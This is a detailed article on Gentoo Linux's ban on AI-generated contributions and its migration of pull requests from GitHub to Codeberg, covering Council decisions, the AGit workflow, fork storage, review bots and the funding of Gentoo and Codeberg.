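A tool that met Carretero's conditions might still not satisfy Górny. He argues in the 2026 essay that even a model trained only on permissively licensed code cannot give authors the credit that most such licences require. According to the Debian message quoted earlier, a model trained purely on free software is impractical anyway, because it also needs a large amount of ordinary text to process requests in English. If Górny is right about attribution, no LLM can meet the copyright condition in the revisiting clause, although current models may well meet the one on quality.

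Council members said in April 2024 that they didn't intend the policy to be permanent in its current form and would review it if circumstances changed. Johnson's temporary ban would have required them to review it, but under the clause they passed, the ban stays until somebody makes a case against it.

Some other projects have looser policies. Debian put a ban to its developers in August (*General Resolution*, 2026), but they rejected it and left disclosure voluntary (Pogorelec, 2026). NetBSD, another free operating system, presumes LLM-generated code to be tainted but lets its core team approve it in writing, according to Gloor. In November, Linuxiac (2026) reported that Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, had dropped its total ban and now tries to keep AI code to a minimum. Gloor also lists six Linux distributions besides Gentoo that have bans.

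### Enforcement and trust

James supported the proposal in 2024 but worried that it was "slightly performative", because Gentoo couldn't enforce it and would depend on people's honesty. Jolly argued that anyone who meant to abuse LLMs would do so regardless. Such a ban may mainly deter conscientious contributors, whose AI-assisted work would have caused the least trouble.

Górny did not think anyone could reliably detect AI-written contributions, and he did not want Gentoo to search for them. The ban's aim was to state that the project does not want them and to "kindly ask users not to do that". Petridis (2026) makes the same case for the GNOME desktop project in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, arguing that such policies exist to shape social norms.

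lkundrak (2024), in *Gentoo bans AI-created contributions*, a comment on LWN's report of the vote, added that code review has always worked this way. A reviewer can't tell whether a contributor copied a file from their employer either. The process relies on trust between the two, and on the contributor knowing which code is acceptable. This is a good answer to the charge that an unenforceable rule is pointless, since Gentoo's certificate of origin is just as hard to enforce and few people want to abolish it. The comparison has a weak spot, however. Everyone knows that stealing an employer's code is wrong, whereas many programmers now use AI all day and may not suspect that a project forbids it. The rule works only on people who have heard of it.

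An explicit rule also makes it easier to reject contributions made with AI. Peter Böhm, a moderator of Gentoo's forum, recalled a chatbot that had posted 76 messages there in one day. His colleagues thought the existing guidelines covered it, because chatbots could not yet write adequate posts. Böhm wondered what they would do about one that could. Under the ban, a developer who learns that a contributor used AI can close the pull request without first proving that the code is bad.

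In the same LWN discussion, snajpa (2024) asked for practical examples of AI spam and called the problem mostly theoretical. Two years later, Górny could point to curl, a widely used data transfer program, which had ended its rewards for bug reports because it received so many worthless ones written by AI. Even with the ban, when Górny finds a really strange bug in a submission, he wonders whether a person or a model made it and, if it was a model, whether the contributor missed the policy or ignored it.

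### Where the ban and GitHub's Copilot conflict

The ban does not require Gentoo to leave GitHub. It covers what people contribute to Gentoo, not the tools a host offers them, so it does not apply to a Copilot button on the page of Gentoo's mirror, which adds nothing to the repository. Gentoo kept accepting pull requests on GitHub after the vote.

The conflict begins when a contributor uses the button to apply a Copilot suggestion. Suppose someone writes an ebuild by hand and opens a pull request on GitHub, where their own account settings trigger a Copilot review. The review flags a missing dependency and suggests a line to fix it, which the contributor applies with a few clicks. The ebuild now contains a line that AI wrote, so the contributor has broken Gentoo's rule, perhaps without knowing it existed. If they had read the comment and typed the line themselves, the word "assistance" in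 the rule would arguably still cover it.

It is less clear whether the review comment itself breaks the rule. Górny's original proposal included messages, but the motion mentions only "content", and a comment on a pull request does not become part of the operating system. heise reported that a user on Gentoo's forum asked in 2024 about using AI to check code for bugs and security holes. The motion's wording does not clearly allow or forbid this.

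GitHub offers Copilot to people while they are preparing contributions to Gentoo, which bans using AI for that work. A newcomer could easily take Copilot's presence on Gentoo's GitHub page as permission to use it. Contributing through Codeberg instead removes the easiest way to break the ban by accident.

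## How Gentoo decided to move and how far it has got

On 23 June 2025, 14 months after the Council banned contributions made with AI, Gentoo's developers began discussing leaving GitHub. The thread on the project mailing list, "The future of Gentoo on GitHub", drew at least 20 messages. GitHub had released its coding agent and a feature for drafting issues with Copilot five weeks earlier. Developers had already argued about Copilot on the list in July 2022, but Gentoo had stayed on GitHub.

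The thread started during the yearly Council election. On 4 July, four days after the results, Górny (2025) asked the new Council in *Council meeting 2025-07-13* for "some initial decision whether this goal is worth pursuing". He asked in particular whether Gentoo should officially ask Codeberg to take its repositories for public contributions. He also suggested finding volunteers to try the site.

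### The vote of July 2025

All seven members attended the new Council's first meeting on 13 July. According to the Gentoo Council summary, Górny recalled that Gentoo had gone to GitHub because it was popular with contributors. He said the site had since deteriorated: its pages were heavy on the browser, reviewing changes was cumbersome, and GitHub was pushing Copilot everywhere. A growing number of developers and contributors also refused to use it. He added that Codeberg was closer to free software principles and looked much like GitHub used to.

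The Council voted unanimously to contact Codeberg about hosting a mirror of the main repository that would accept contributions. It seems never to have voted on leaving GitHub, in July or later, which may be why the public announcements were so tentative.

### How much Copilot mattered

When Gentoo announced its plan in January 2026, it said it was moving "mostly" because of the attempts to force Copilot on its repositories, and gave no other reason. Six months earlier, Górny had given the Council four reasons, of which Copilot was the third.

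The order of complaints in a meeting summary is weak evidence of how much each one mattered. The fact that some had nothing to do with Copilot is more telling. GitHub's pages would still have been slow to load and awkward for reviewing code even if GitHub had let users block Copilot completely.

Some contributors' refusal to use GitHub may have mattered most in practice. Gentoo kept a mirror there to reach contributors, so each one who refused to use it made the mirror less useful. The Council's summary doesn't include their number or their reasons. Some may have been avoiding Copilot, which would make it a cause of two of Górny's four complaints. Others may have objected to Microsoft or to GitHub's own software being proprietary, as some programmers had long before Copilot existed.

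The public version may be narrower because somebody else wrote it. In December, Andreas Hüttel was collecting material for the annual review in which the announcement appeared, and the review had only a few lines for the subject. Copilot may also have bothered Gentoo's developers more by January than it had in July. GitHub kept adding to it, but the main additions to Copilot reviews in those months were options that an organization had to turn on.

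Copilot probably explains why Gentoo acted when it did, since the mailing list thread followed so soon after GitHub's releases in May. It is less convincing as the whole reason for leaving, because Górny's other complaints suggest that Gentoo would have been unhappy on GitHub even without Copilot. The January announcement, read alone, might give the opposite impression.

### The alternatives

Council members first wanted to be sure that Codeberg was comfortable with the extra load, because Gentoo's repository is demanding to host. They also discussed options for the GitHub mirror, including keeping it as a read-only copy so that people could still find and download the repository. Somebody asked whether GitHub would let them disable pull requests on it, but GitHub had no such setting until February 2026.

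Another option was to accept contributions on both sites. Some members feared this would create too many channels. People could already send changes through the bug tracker, the mailing list and private email, so GitHub and Codeberg would bring the total to five. Developers have to watch each channel, and two contributors can easily prepare the same update without noticing each other's work.

The third possibility was for Gentoo to run more services itself, but the Council did not consider this "a viable alternative" at the time, and the summary includes no reason. Self-hosting would have fitted Gentoo's habit of keeping important things on its own servers, and Forgejo, the software behind Codeberg, is free for anyone to install.

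Lack of money is one possible explanation. *Gentoo Linux 2025 Review*, a copy of a Hacker News discussion, quotes the project's own figures for the year to June 2025. The Gentoo Foundation took in $12,066, more than 80 percent of it from individual donors. Gentoo received another $8,471 through Software in the Public Interest (SPI), a US non-profit that manages money for free software projects and is taking over the foundation's role.

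That is very little for an operating system, but it can pay for a server. In December, the Council and the foundation's trustees unanimously approved renting one from the German company Hetzner for €104 to €109 a month, according to the meeting summary (Gentoo, 2025). Gentoo wanted it to build packages and installation images, but a similar machine could probably have run a small forge.

Gentoo would also have needed volunteers to install security updates, remove spam accounts and restore the site after failures, for as long as contributors depended on the forge. Finding them would probably have been harder than finding €104 a month. Even the move to Codeberg, which needed much less work, soon depended largely on one person.

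### From the trial plan to the opening

In September, Górny and Eli Schwartz were both in touch with Codeberg about the size of the repository, which Gentoo (2025) noted "may limit feasibility". By the Council's meeting on 12 October, Codeberg's board had replied that size was not an immediate problem. Sam James led a discussion at the meeting about how to run a trial.

According to Gentoo's summary (2025), the Council wanted continuous integration (CI), which runs automated tests on each proposed change, to work before the trial began. The summary calls this "the gating factor". Without CI, reviewers would have had to check changes by hand or accept more broken ebuilds. The Council considered running a program on one of Gentoo's own machines that would take jobs from Codeberg and check the changed packages with pkgcheck, Gentoo's tool for finding mistakes in ebuilds. This would reduce Codeberg's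 computing work but give Gentoo another service to maintain.

The Council also needed volunteers to review contributions. During the trial, the main reviewers and the Proxy Maintainers project would cover both sites but give Codeberg priority where they could. This was a sensible way to get people to switch, because even contributors with no opinion about Copilot had reason to expect a faster review on Codeberg.

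Once the trial started, Gentoo would name Codeberg as the preferred channel in its documentation and update the bots that assign pull requests to maintainers. Nobody objected, so the Council agreed to start preparing without a formal vote.

The Council asked for a list of conditions for starting the trial, but the summary includes no end date and no test of whether the trial had worked. Gentoo could therefore keep accepting contributions in both places indefinitely, an arrangement that had worried some members in July.

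The November agenda was mainly about encryption keys and had no separate item for Codeberg. By the next meeting, Gentoo's bug tracker had an entry for the migration, number 965878, which is a tracker bug that collects the tasks for the move.

The log of the 14 December meeting, published by Gentoo (2025), reveals more than the summary. James said they needed to merge the work of laumann, a volunteer who was adding Codeberg support to pram, the program developers use to merge pull requests. Górny had finally started trying out pull requests on Codeberg himself. Then he wrote, "but honestly, i don't think i have time to work on this properly". He expected the rest to be "almost entirely laumann's doing" and said it was time for a new generation to take over.

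The person who had brought the proposal to the Council was too busy to carry it out, and progress depended mainly on one volunteer. This is common in free software, where a council can approve a plan but can't order anyone to do the work. It also helps explain the lack of a deadline.

Even so, the work went quickly. In a note added to the summary after the meeting, Górny reported that merging pull requests from Codeberg now worked and that a version of pram with Codeberg support was out. By the time Gentoo told the public on 5 January that it "considers and plans" to migrate, it had already agreed on a trial and built an essential part of the system.

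At a meeting on 8 February, Gentoo (2026) recorded the migration as "Work in progress". Somebody there suggested encouraging wider use of Codeberg and updating the wiki's instructions for AGit, which lets contributors open a pull request without a fork. The mirror opened to contributors eight days later, seven months after the Council had voted to contact Codeberg.

### Where the migration stands

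Three weeks after the opening, James told the Council that the migration was going well. According to the Gentoo Council summary of 8 March, the main problem so far was that contributors had made 27 forks, which took up so much space that Codeberg asked Gentoo to disable them. The Council agreed to rely on AGit as long as Codeberg replaced the "Fork" button with a link to a guide, and Codeberg accepted.

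James's assessment is now nine months old, and the state of the migration in December 2026 is harder to establish. The main ebuild repository is on Codeberg and takes pull requests there. It is Gentoo's largest and busiest repository, so Gentoo started with the hardest one to host. It is also the only one the Council's July motion covered. It is not clear whether Gentoo accepts contributions on Codeberg yet for its other GitHub mirrors, which include Portage, GURU, a tool called Sandbox and a test collection for the KDE desktop.

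It is also unclear whether Gentoo still accepts pull requests on GitHub, as it did in February. The package website now directs new contributors only to Codeberg, as the Council had intended for the trial, but Gentoo may have stopped advertising the GitHub mirror without closing it to pull requests.

One reason to phase out pull requests on GitHub slowly is that some are still open. If Gentoo turned them off, contributors with open pull requests would have to submit them again, as they did after the 2018 break-in. One version of the package website's pull request page shows a pull request from 25 June 2025, for a new version of the network tool packit, directly above an invitation to use Codeberg. The pull request's number, 42747, is far too high for Codeberg, so it must come from GitHub.

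The first step of Gentoo's migration appears to have succeeded. Contributors can work on the main repository without GitHub and its Copilot buttons, which is most of what Górny asked for. Gentoo as a whole hasn't left GitHub, and the migration appears to have no announced end.

### How many contributions reach Codeberg

Three pull requests on Gentoo's package website give an estimate of how busy the Codeberg mirror was in its first weeks. Number 269 dates from 9 March 2026, number 426 from 26 March and number 516 from 4 April. The count rose by 247 in just under 26 days, or about 9.5 a day. It rose by about 9.1 a day before 26 March and 10.5 a day afterwards, but the period is too short to conclude that activity was growing.

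The count includes issues, so the true number of pull requests may be a little lower, though there are probably few issues because Gentoo has its own bug tracker. Some of the first 269 numbers belong to tests from before the opening on 16 February, and Górny was already trying out pull requests in December. Counting all 269 from the opening would therefore be more misleading, giving almost 13 a day up to 9 March.

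The packit pull request's number provides the end point for a similar calculation for GitHub, which also numbers issues and pull requests together. Gentoo moved its main repository to git in August 2015. If the numbering on GitHub began then, it had risen by an average of just under 12 a day by June 2025.

Codeberg was therefore receiving about four-fifths of GitHub's long-run average within two months of opening. This is a strong start, since many contributors would have needed a new account. However, the ten-year average may be far from GitHub's rate in 2025, and the figures don't show how many people still used GitHub in the spring of 2026. Some of Codeberg's activity may also have come from people who had refused to use GitHub.

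The contributions were varied, too. Number 516 is a routine update by the maintainer of Gentoo's package for Bear, a programming tool, that adds version 4.1.1. Number 269 changes code shared by ebuilds for programs written in Rust, and number 426 proposes a change across the whole collection. A mistake in either of the last two could break many packages at once, so people were already using Codeberg for work that needs careful review.

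The website also labels these pull requests to show whether they have been assigned to a maintainer and linked to a bug report. The packit pull request on GitHub has the same kind of labels, so Gentoo seems to have carried over at least part of the automatic sorting that the Council wanted in October.

### The search for sponsors

Gentoo hosts its own primary repository and said in its January announcement that it had "no plans to change that" (quoted in Slashdot's *Gentoo Linux Plans Migration from GitHub*). Hosting it became harder during 2026 as sponsors withdrew, and on 7 October the project appealed for replacements.

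Rudra (2026) reported in *Gentoo Needs Your Help! Several Sponsors Have Pulled Out* that Gentoo would accept virtual machines as well as physical servers. According to the wish list that Hall reproduces, a useful virtual machine needs only two processor cores, 4 gigabytes of memory and 25 gigabytes of storage, less than an ordinary laptop has. Gentoo is moving to cloud hosting where it can, but many of its services are single large programs that don't suit the more flexible kinds of cloud hosting.

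A company with old servers in its own racks can also lend them. The company would still own and maintain the hardware. Gentoo would run the operating system and ask for notice before having to move its services. Donated machines are harder to place because Gentoo can currently receive them only in the United States, but mostly needs rack space in other countries.

Gentoo had already seen the danger of relying on sponsors. In 2025 it published an appeal, carried on the free software directory Open Hub, for the Open Source Lab at Oregon State University. The lab hosted several of Gentoo's main servers, as well as development machines with unusual processors, and Gentoo called it "critical" to its operation. The lab's sponsors had been giving less and the university could no longer cover the loss, so the lab needed $250,000 within two weeks to avoid closing.

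To stay independent of GitHub, Gentoo therefore depends on other organizations, any of which may run out of money or change its priorities. Spreading the servers among several sponsors makes it less likely that one decision will stop everything, but several sponsors withdrew in the same year. Donations can't easily replace sponsorship, because the project's entire income in fiscal 2025 would have rented only about a dozen servers like the one from Hetzner.

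Gentoo has had difficulty collecting donations during the change from the foundation to SPI. In March 2026, James told the Council that one donor's regular payment to SPI was being billed at $0 and that a fair number of recurring donations were still going to the foundation's old PayPal account.

Despite the shortage, Gentoo said it strongly preferred sponsors whose goals matched its own. This is consistent with leaving GitHub over how its owner runs the site, but may reduce the number of companies that can help.

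The appeal makes Gentoo look less likely to run its own forge than it did in July 2025, and strengthens the case for keeping a read-only copy on GitHub. Gentoo could rebuild its main repository from any full copy, whether on GitHub, Codeberg or a developer's laptop. It could not restore its bug tracker from these copies, because the tracker is a separate database.

Losing the primary server would still disrupt Gentoo more than losing GitHub for a few days did in 2018. Contributors could keep opening pull requests on Codeberg, but developers would have nowhere to merge them until Gentoo set up a replacement.

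## How a contribution reaches Gentoo through Codeberg

On 4 April 2026, at 10:37 UTC, a Codeberg user called DarthGandalf opened pull request number 516, which added version 4.1.1 of Bear to Gentoo. Bear records the commands that compile a program so that other tools can analyse its code. Sam James committed the change to Gentoo's own repository at 16:05 UTC the next day. The commit log on Gentoo's *dev-util/bear* page lists Alexey Sokolov, who became the package's maintainer in March 2024, as the author. The Codeberg mirror is for contributors like Sokolov, whose changes in that log were all committed by other people.

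The ebuild went from Sokolov's computer to Codeberg as a proposal, then to James's computer and on to Gentoo's server. The next mirror update copied it back to Codeberg as part of Gentoo.

### Preparing the update

A contributor first needs a copy of the repository. In its February announcement, Gentoo told people to clone it from git.gentoo.org over SSH, an encrypted connection for people with an account on the server. Outsiders don't have an account, so one who copied the announcement's commands exactly would probably have failed at the first command. On its page about code repositories, Gentoo directs outsiders to anongit.gentoo.org, where anyone can download but nobody can upload.

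The full history is a large download. In an older message to Gentoo's developer mailing list, Brian reported that GitHub had cut off a full clone after about a gigabyte. Anyone who doesn't need the history can avoid this by adding `--depth=1` to the clone command, which fetches only the current files.

An ebuild's version number is part of its file name, so the simplest update is a copy of the old ebuild under a new name. Often the ebuild must also reflect changes in the program. *x11-libs/pango* (Schmelting, 2025) updated Gentoo's package for Pango, a text layout library. The new version needed a different tool to build its documentation, and the project's home page had moved. Sokolov's update to Bear included a small patch to the program itself.

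The contributor also updates the package's Manifest, a file of checksums that lets Portage detect a damaged or altered download. Then they build and test the package, run pkgcheck and commit the result. The commit message needs a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. This line serves as the certificate of origin.

### Opening a pull request with AGit

Gentoo recommends AGit for the next step. With an invented branch name and topic, the commands from the announcement look like this:

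```
git remote add codeberg <address of Gentoo's mirror>
git checkout -b bear-update
git push codeberg HEAD:refs/for/master -o topic="bear-4.1.1"
```

The first command gives the Codeberg mirror a short name, and a contributor only has to run it once. The second starts a branch, a separate line of work on the contributor's computer. After committing the new ebuild there, the contributor runs the third command, which uploads the commit and opens the pull request. `HEAD` means the latest commit on the current branch.

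The unusual part is `refs/for/master`. A ref in git is a name that points to a commit. The full name of the main branch on Codeberg is `refs/heads/master`, and an ordinary push would move that name to a newer commit. Codeberg rejects such pushes from outsiders because otherwise anyone could rewrite the mirror.

Forgejo treats a push to any name starting with `refs/for/` as a proposal for the branch named after the prefix. A push to `refs/for/master`, which isn't itself a branch, therefore proposes commits for `master` without changing it. Forgejo stores the new commits and looks for an open pull request from the same user with the same topic. If there isn't one, it creates a numbered pull request. It then points another name, such as `refs/pull/516/head`, at the newest proposed commit.

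According to Forgejo's *AGit Workflow Usage*, the user needs permission to open pull requests but not to write to the repository. The topic is required because Forgejo uses it to match later pushes to the right pull request. The title and description are optional, and Forgejo takes them from the first commit if the contributor leaves them out. A description of several lines has to be encoded in base64, which turns text into a string without line breaks. Most people will probably write a good commit message instead.

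If a reviewer asks for another change, the contributor can add a second commit and push again with the same topic. Forgejo adds the commit to the open pull request. If a developer has already merged or closed that pull request, the same command opens a new one.

To correct the original commit, the contributor has to add `-o force-push=true` when pushing. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, so an amended commit is a new commit, and pushing it would remove the old one from the pull request. Git normally rejects a push that discards commits, and the option allows it. Forgejo's manual is inconsistent about what happens without the option. One passage warns that the push will fail, and another that it will open a second pull request.

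The manual also describes a neater method, which Gentoo left out of the announcement. The contributor changes two git settings to connect their local branch to `refs/pull/516/head`. After that, a plain `git push` updates the pull request, and `git push --force` replaces amended commits without the special option. Gentoo's version takes longer to type, but it is easier to copy from a web page and doesn't require the pull request's number.

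AGit resembles the workflow of Gerrit, an older code review system in which people also propose changes by pushing to `refs/for/`. Gerrit uses an identifier in each commit's message to track that commit through revisions. Forgejo doesn't support these identifiers and instead tracks the whole pull request by its topic.

Gentoo packages AGitjo, an add-on for the Emacs editor that puts AGit's commands in a menu. Its maintainer, Thomas Bracht Laumann Jespersen, is apparently the laumann who did most of the technical work for the migration.

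### Why a fork takes more steps and more space

With a fork, the contributor forks the repository on the forge, waits for the copy, adds it as a remote and pushes a branch to it. Then they open the fork in a browser, find the branch and click a button to start the pull request, as in the instructions for GCC's *Experiment*, a trial of a forge by developers of the GCC compiler. AGit replaces everything after the local commit with one push. It also leaves nothing on the contributor's account, whereas a fork goes out of date as soon as the original changes and stays there until its owner deletes it.

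A contributor can also use a fork to publish unfinished work and try out automated tests before asking for a review. With AGit, unfinished work either stays on the contributor's computer or goes straight to Gentoo as a pull request. Forgejo has a separate push address for drafts, but it currently has no effect.

The larger difference is in storage. When the Codeberg mirror opened, somebody on an internet forum put the size of Gentoo's repository on GitHub at about 20 GiB (one GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes). If each of the roughly 2,200 forks that Gentoo has there were a full copy, they would take up

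20 GiB × 2,200 = 44,000 GiB, or about 43 TiB.

The 20 GiB figure needs confirming. It may include commits from pull requests and forks; another participant in the same discussion pointed out that a figure for a different distribution covered all its forks. The size also depends on how well git has compressed the data. Brian found that git removed duplicates poorly in this repository unless someone repacked it periodically, and could find no way to make GitHub do so. If a well-packed copy took only 2 GiB, 2,200 nearly identical copies would still take 4.3 TiB.

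GitHub doesn't have to store every fork in full, because forks can share data. Git saves every version of a file, every folder listing and every commit as an object, and names each object with a hash of its contents. Identical files therefore have the same object name in every copy of a repository. GitLab, another forge, uses this to share objects between forks through a git feature called alternates. The server keeps the common objects in one pool, and each fork stores a pointer to the pool and only the objects the pool lacks. When git can't find an object in the fork, it looks in the pool.

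With this arrangement, the storage a fork needs hardly depends on the size of the original. If each of the 2,200 owners had added 10 MiB of work, the forks would need about 21 GiB in total, plus one copy of the pool. The host must keep the forks on the same machine as the pool, because a fork can borrow objects only from a local repository. It must also avoid deleting old objects from the pool while a fork still uses them, or the fork will break.

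Codeberg seems to have had little of this benefit, judging by the space the Gentoo Council recorded for the 27 forks there. The forks would have taken up 540 GiB at 20 GiB each, or 54 GiB at 2 GiB each. Both totals are far larger than the changes 27 people had probably made.

AGit saves this space without a shared pool because the proposed commits go directly into the main repository, which already has everything else. Sokolov's commit changed three files: the ebuild, the patch and the Manifest. Git stores at most eight new objects for it: the three files, the four folder listings that lead to them, and the commit. When a pull request comes from a fork, Forgejo also copies its new objects into the main repository, so reviewers can fetch both kinds of pull request in the same way. The host then stores an extra copy of a million commits in the fork, which the review doesn't need.

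### Package checks

After Sokolov's push, Gentoo had to test the change and find a reviewer. It had automated both jobs on GitHub, and one of its older guides describes how.

Every 20 minutes, a script picked one open pull request, prepared an index of the ebuilds and ran pkgcheck on the whole repository. Checking only the changed package would have been much faster, but it would have missed errors the change caused in other packages. For example, deleting an old version of a library can break a package that still depends on it. Gentoo even encouraged its own developers, who can commit directly, to open pull requests to test package removals.

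If pkgcheck found problems, the script compared them with those in the version of the repository the contributor had started from. It listed new and existing problems separately, so that contributors were not blamed for other people's mistakes. Contributors reran the checks by pushing an amended commit.

The script could check one pull request every 20 minutes, or 72 a day. That was well above the average of about 12 new pull requests a day on GitHub, but each correction needed another check, and a busy afternoon could produce a queue. Someone sixth in line would have waited around two hours.

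pkgcheck reads ebuilds but doesn't install the programs, and the script reported only severe problems. An example from Bear shows what such a check can miss. On 28 March, James committed Sokolov's ebuild for version 4.1.0. Eighteen minutes later he committed a correction, also by Sokolov, which added bash to the list of programs that Bear needs when it runs. The ebuild had been perfectly valid without that line. Only somebody who knew Bear, or ran it on a system where bash was missing, could have noticed the omission.

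Gentoo could keep pkgcheck unchanged for Codeberg. It had to adapt the code that finds open pull requests, fetches them, and posts the results where contributors can see them. GitHub and Forgejo both let outside programs do these things, but with different commands and response formats. Under the plan Gentoo considered in October 2025, Codeberg would trigger the checks itself, so a check could start when a pull request arrived instead of waiting for a script that runs every 20 minutes.

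### Finding a reviewer

A second script on GitHub ran every four minutes and assigned new pull requests. Each package has a file that lists its maintainers. The script used these files to find the maintainers of every package in the pull request, looked up their GitHub names, and notified them in a comment. It read the files from Gentoo's current repository rather than from the pull request, so contributors couldn't choose their own reviewers by editing a file.

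The script assigned pull requests for new packages and packages without a maintainer to the Proxy Maintainers project. It left changes to shared code unassigned. It also left a pull request unassigned if it affected packages with more than five different sets of maintainers, to avoid notifying many people about a change that barely concerned them. If none of a package's maintainers had a GitHub account, the script marked the pull request as impossible to assign.

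The labels on the first Codeberg pull requests fit the same rules. Gentoo lists Sokolov's as "assigned" and "self-maintained" because Sokolov was also the maintainer. Two broader changes from the same weeks were both labeled "need assignment". Automatic assignment therefore seems to work for simple updates, while a person still has to find reviewers for the changes that could do the most damage. GitHub contributions worked the same way, which is probably sensible because you can't tell from a list of maintainers who understands a broad change.

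Reviewers' usernames did not carry over automatically from GitHub to Codeberg. A script that notifies people on Codeberg needs their usernames there, and it cannot notify a maintainer who has no account. During the trial, a package's maintainer could therefore be on GitHub while a pull request for the package was on Codeberg.

Anyone may comment on a pull request, but only the responsible developer decides whether to accept it. Gentoo's guide advises reviewers to ask for less when the change is small. If a contributor only updates a version, the reviewer shouldn't demand fixes for minor faults already in the old ebuild. An entirely new ebuild should be in excellent condition before it is merged. The reviewer can comment on a typing mistake and correct it while merging, so the contributor doesn't have to amend and push again.

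Moving to another forge does not add reviewers. According to Gentoo Wiki's *Creating GitHub Pull Requests*, the Proxy Maintainers project had too few people to handle the many new packages, and it was better for newcomers to submit them to GURU. Sokolov's pull request went through in little more than a day, but it was a routine update from someone James had worked with many times. Schmelting's Pango update took four days from commit to merge on GitHub in 2025. Two cases are too few to tell whether either site is faster.

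### Merging into Gentoo's own repository

Merging a pull request with the button on either forge would change only the mirror, and the next update from Gentoo's server would discard the change. Developers instead have to download the change and push it to git.gentoo.org.

Developers can merge a pull request by hand with git or use pram. As Gentoo's *PRam* documentation explains for GitHub, a developer types `pram` and the pull request number. The program downloads the commits, checks that the contributor has signed them off, and adds a link to the pull request in the commit message. The developer can edit the message and link the change to a bug report before pram applies the commits to the developer's copy of the repository. pram can also merge patches attached to reports on Gentoo's bug tracker, so developers can use much the same routine for GitHub, Codeberg and the tracker.

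pram applies each commit with `git am`, a git command that turns a patch into a new commit. The new commit keeps the contributor as author and records the developer as committer, which is why Gentoo's log has both Sokolov's name and James's beside the Bear update. The developer adds a sign-off as well, and takes responsibility for the change. Schmelting's finished commit from 2025 has both signatures, with two links to the GitHub pull request between them.

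The new commit has a different identifier from the one in the pull request because the committer and the message have changed. A forge can recognise that a pull request is finished if the same commit appears in the main branch, but here it never does. GitHub still closed the pull request if the commit message contained a "Closes" line with the right address. If a developer forgot the line, somebody had to close the pull request by hand.

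Gentoo's merging support for Codeberg, completed in December 2025, included git hooks, which are programs that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a server receives a push. These hooks probably handle the links between commits and pull requests, so that a merge on Gentoo's server also closes the pull request on Codeberg. Otherwise, finished pull requests would stay open and reviewers would waste time on them.

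On 5 April, James pushed two commits by Sokolov, timestamped one second apart. One added Bear 4.1.1 and the other removed the previous version. The push made Bear 4.1.1 part of Gentoo, regardless of what Codeberg's copy contained. Gentoo's server passed the commits to the mirrors, and users received the new ebuild when they next updated. On 2 May, Górny corrected the ebuild's one-line description, which a developer can do without anyone's approval. The next day, four weeks after the push, James committed Sokolov's ebuild for version 4.1.2, which replaced it.

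### What has become harder

A GitHub user first has to register with Codeberg, confirm an email address and normally upload an SSH key, which proves their identity when they push changes. This takes a few minutes, which hardly matters to a regular contributor but may put off someone who only wants to fix a typo.

With AGit, contributors push to a repository that they can't write to. Most programmers who have used a forge know how to fork, but many have never pushed this way, and the command looks as if it should fail. A contributor who forgets the topic gets an error, and one who changes it by accident opens a second pull request. Codeberg no longer offers forks of Gentoo's repository, so contributors can't use the method they know instead. People who edit files in the browser are probably worse off, because forges usually create a fork in the background when an outsider does that.

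However, few people who write an ebuild are new to the command line. Contributors have to build the package on a Gentoo system to test it, and Gentoo expects its users to be comfortable with that. Learning one more git command is easy by comparison, and AGit should save effort over several contributions. It is most likely to deter people who only occasionally contribute small corrections.

While Gentoo accepts pull requests on both GitHub and Codeberg, reviewers have more work, as some Council members had feared, and the automatic checks and assignments have to work on both sites. Gentoo also still has to adapt its old scripts when GitHub changes something, although it would rather people used the new ones.

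The remaining difficulty is with automated tests, and it will matter more when smaller repositories move. Many projects on GitHub use GitHub Actions, which starts a fresh virtual machine for each test and follows a script stored in the repository. Codeberg has two similar systems, Forgejo Actions and Woodpecker. Forgejo Actions uses scripts that look much like GitHub's, but its developers do not promise that a GitHub script will work unchanged. Woodpecker uses its own script format.

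Even a script in the right format can depend on GitHub in less obvious ways. It may need software preinstalled on GitHub's machines, use ready-made steps that other people publish on GitHub, or post its results through GitHub's API. Someone has to find and replace each of these dependencies, and also find a machine to run the tests on, because Codeberg has much less computing power to give away.

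Gentoo largely avoided this with its main repository because it had never run its package checks on GitHub's test service, GitHub Actions. Portage, a more typical software project, does use GitHub Actions, so moving its contributions to Codeberg means rewriting test scripts as well as redirecting bots. However, Portage's history is far smaller than the main repository's, so forks of it would take up very little storage on Codeberg.

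## Codeberg's capacity, funding and rule on AI-written projects

In November 2025, three months before Gentoo opened its mirror there, Codeberg ran on three servers. It had just replaced a server that was limited to one processor by a damaged socket with a donated machine. Codeberg reported this in a letter to its members, along with totals of more than 300,000 repositories and 200,000 user accounts. It had two part-time employees. Andreas Shimokawa looked after the servers and wrote software, and Anja Hänel had joined in September to take over administrative work.

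### Members and money

Codeberg e.V. has no owner. Its members discuss proposals at a yearly assembly and vote on them afterwards. Every two years they elect up to eight people to a Presidium, which sets the site's direction. The Presidium appoints an Executive Board of up to three people, who run the site day to day and are liable for it.

Codeberg's association had 1,208 members in November 2025, of whom 786 could vote. Nearly all the others were supporting members, who pay but have no vote. Companies can join only as supporting members, and 61 had done so. People who contribute to Gentoo through a Codeberg account can't vote on Codeberg's decisions unless they join the association as voting members.

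When Codeberg published its 2026 budget, it had 1,691 paying members, about 40 percent more than in November. Voting members approve the budget, and auditors check that spending follows the bylaws. Robertson (2026), in *Does publishing open source finances give members a say?*, compared eight other open source foundations and associations and found none that let anyone outside the board vote on the annual budget.

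Codeberg spent about €300 in 2019. It now spends far more, but it still has no large sponsor or investor and is funded by membership fees and donations. The donation site Liberapay lists 238 people who give it a total of €462.76 a week, or about €24,000 a year. Gentoo's own servers depend on a few sponsors, several of which withdrew in 2026. Codeberg is less vulnerable to such withdrawals because no single member or donor pays for much of it.

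Codeberg owns its hardware, so it doesn't pay higher rent when prices rise, but it does pay more to replace or add a drive. In its July 2026 blog post *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, the association wrote that a type of storage drive it had bought for €700 a few years earlier now cost €3,700 and was often out of stock. One such drive would use up eight weeks of Codeberg's Liberapay donations.

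Codeberg saves money by using old equipment. The November letter described a plan to run automated tests on retired servers for four to eight hours a day, when solar power was available, and another to turn broken Apple laptops into test machines. Both are sensible ways to stretch donations, but neither suggests that Codeberg has computing power to spare, so Gentoo's idea of checking ebuilds on its own machine fits well.

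### Crawlers, attacks and outages

In the same letter, the association reported that Codeberg slowed down sharply every few days. Its administrators could usually fix this by restarting Forgejo to clear a backlog of database queries, but they had not yet found the cause.

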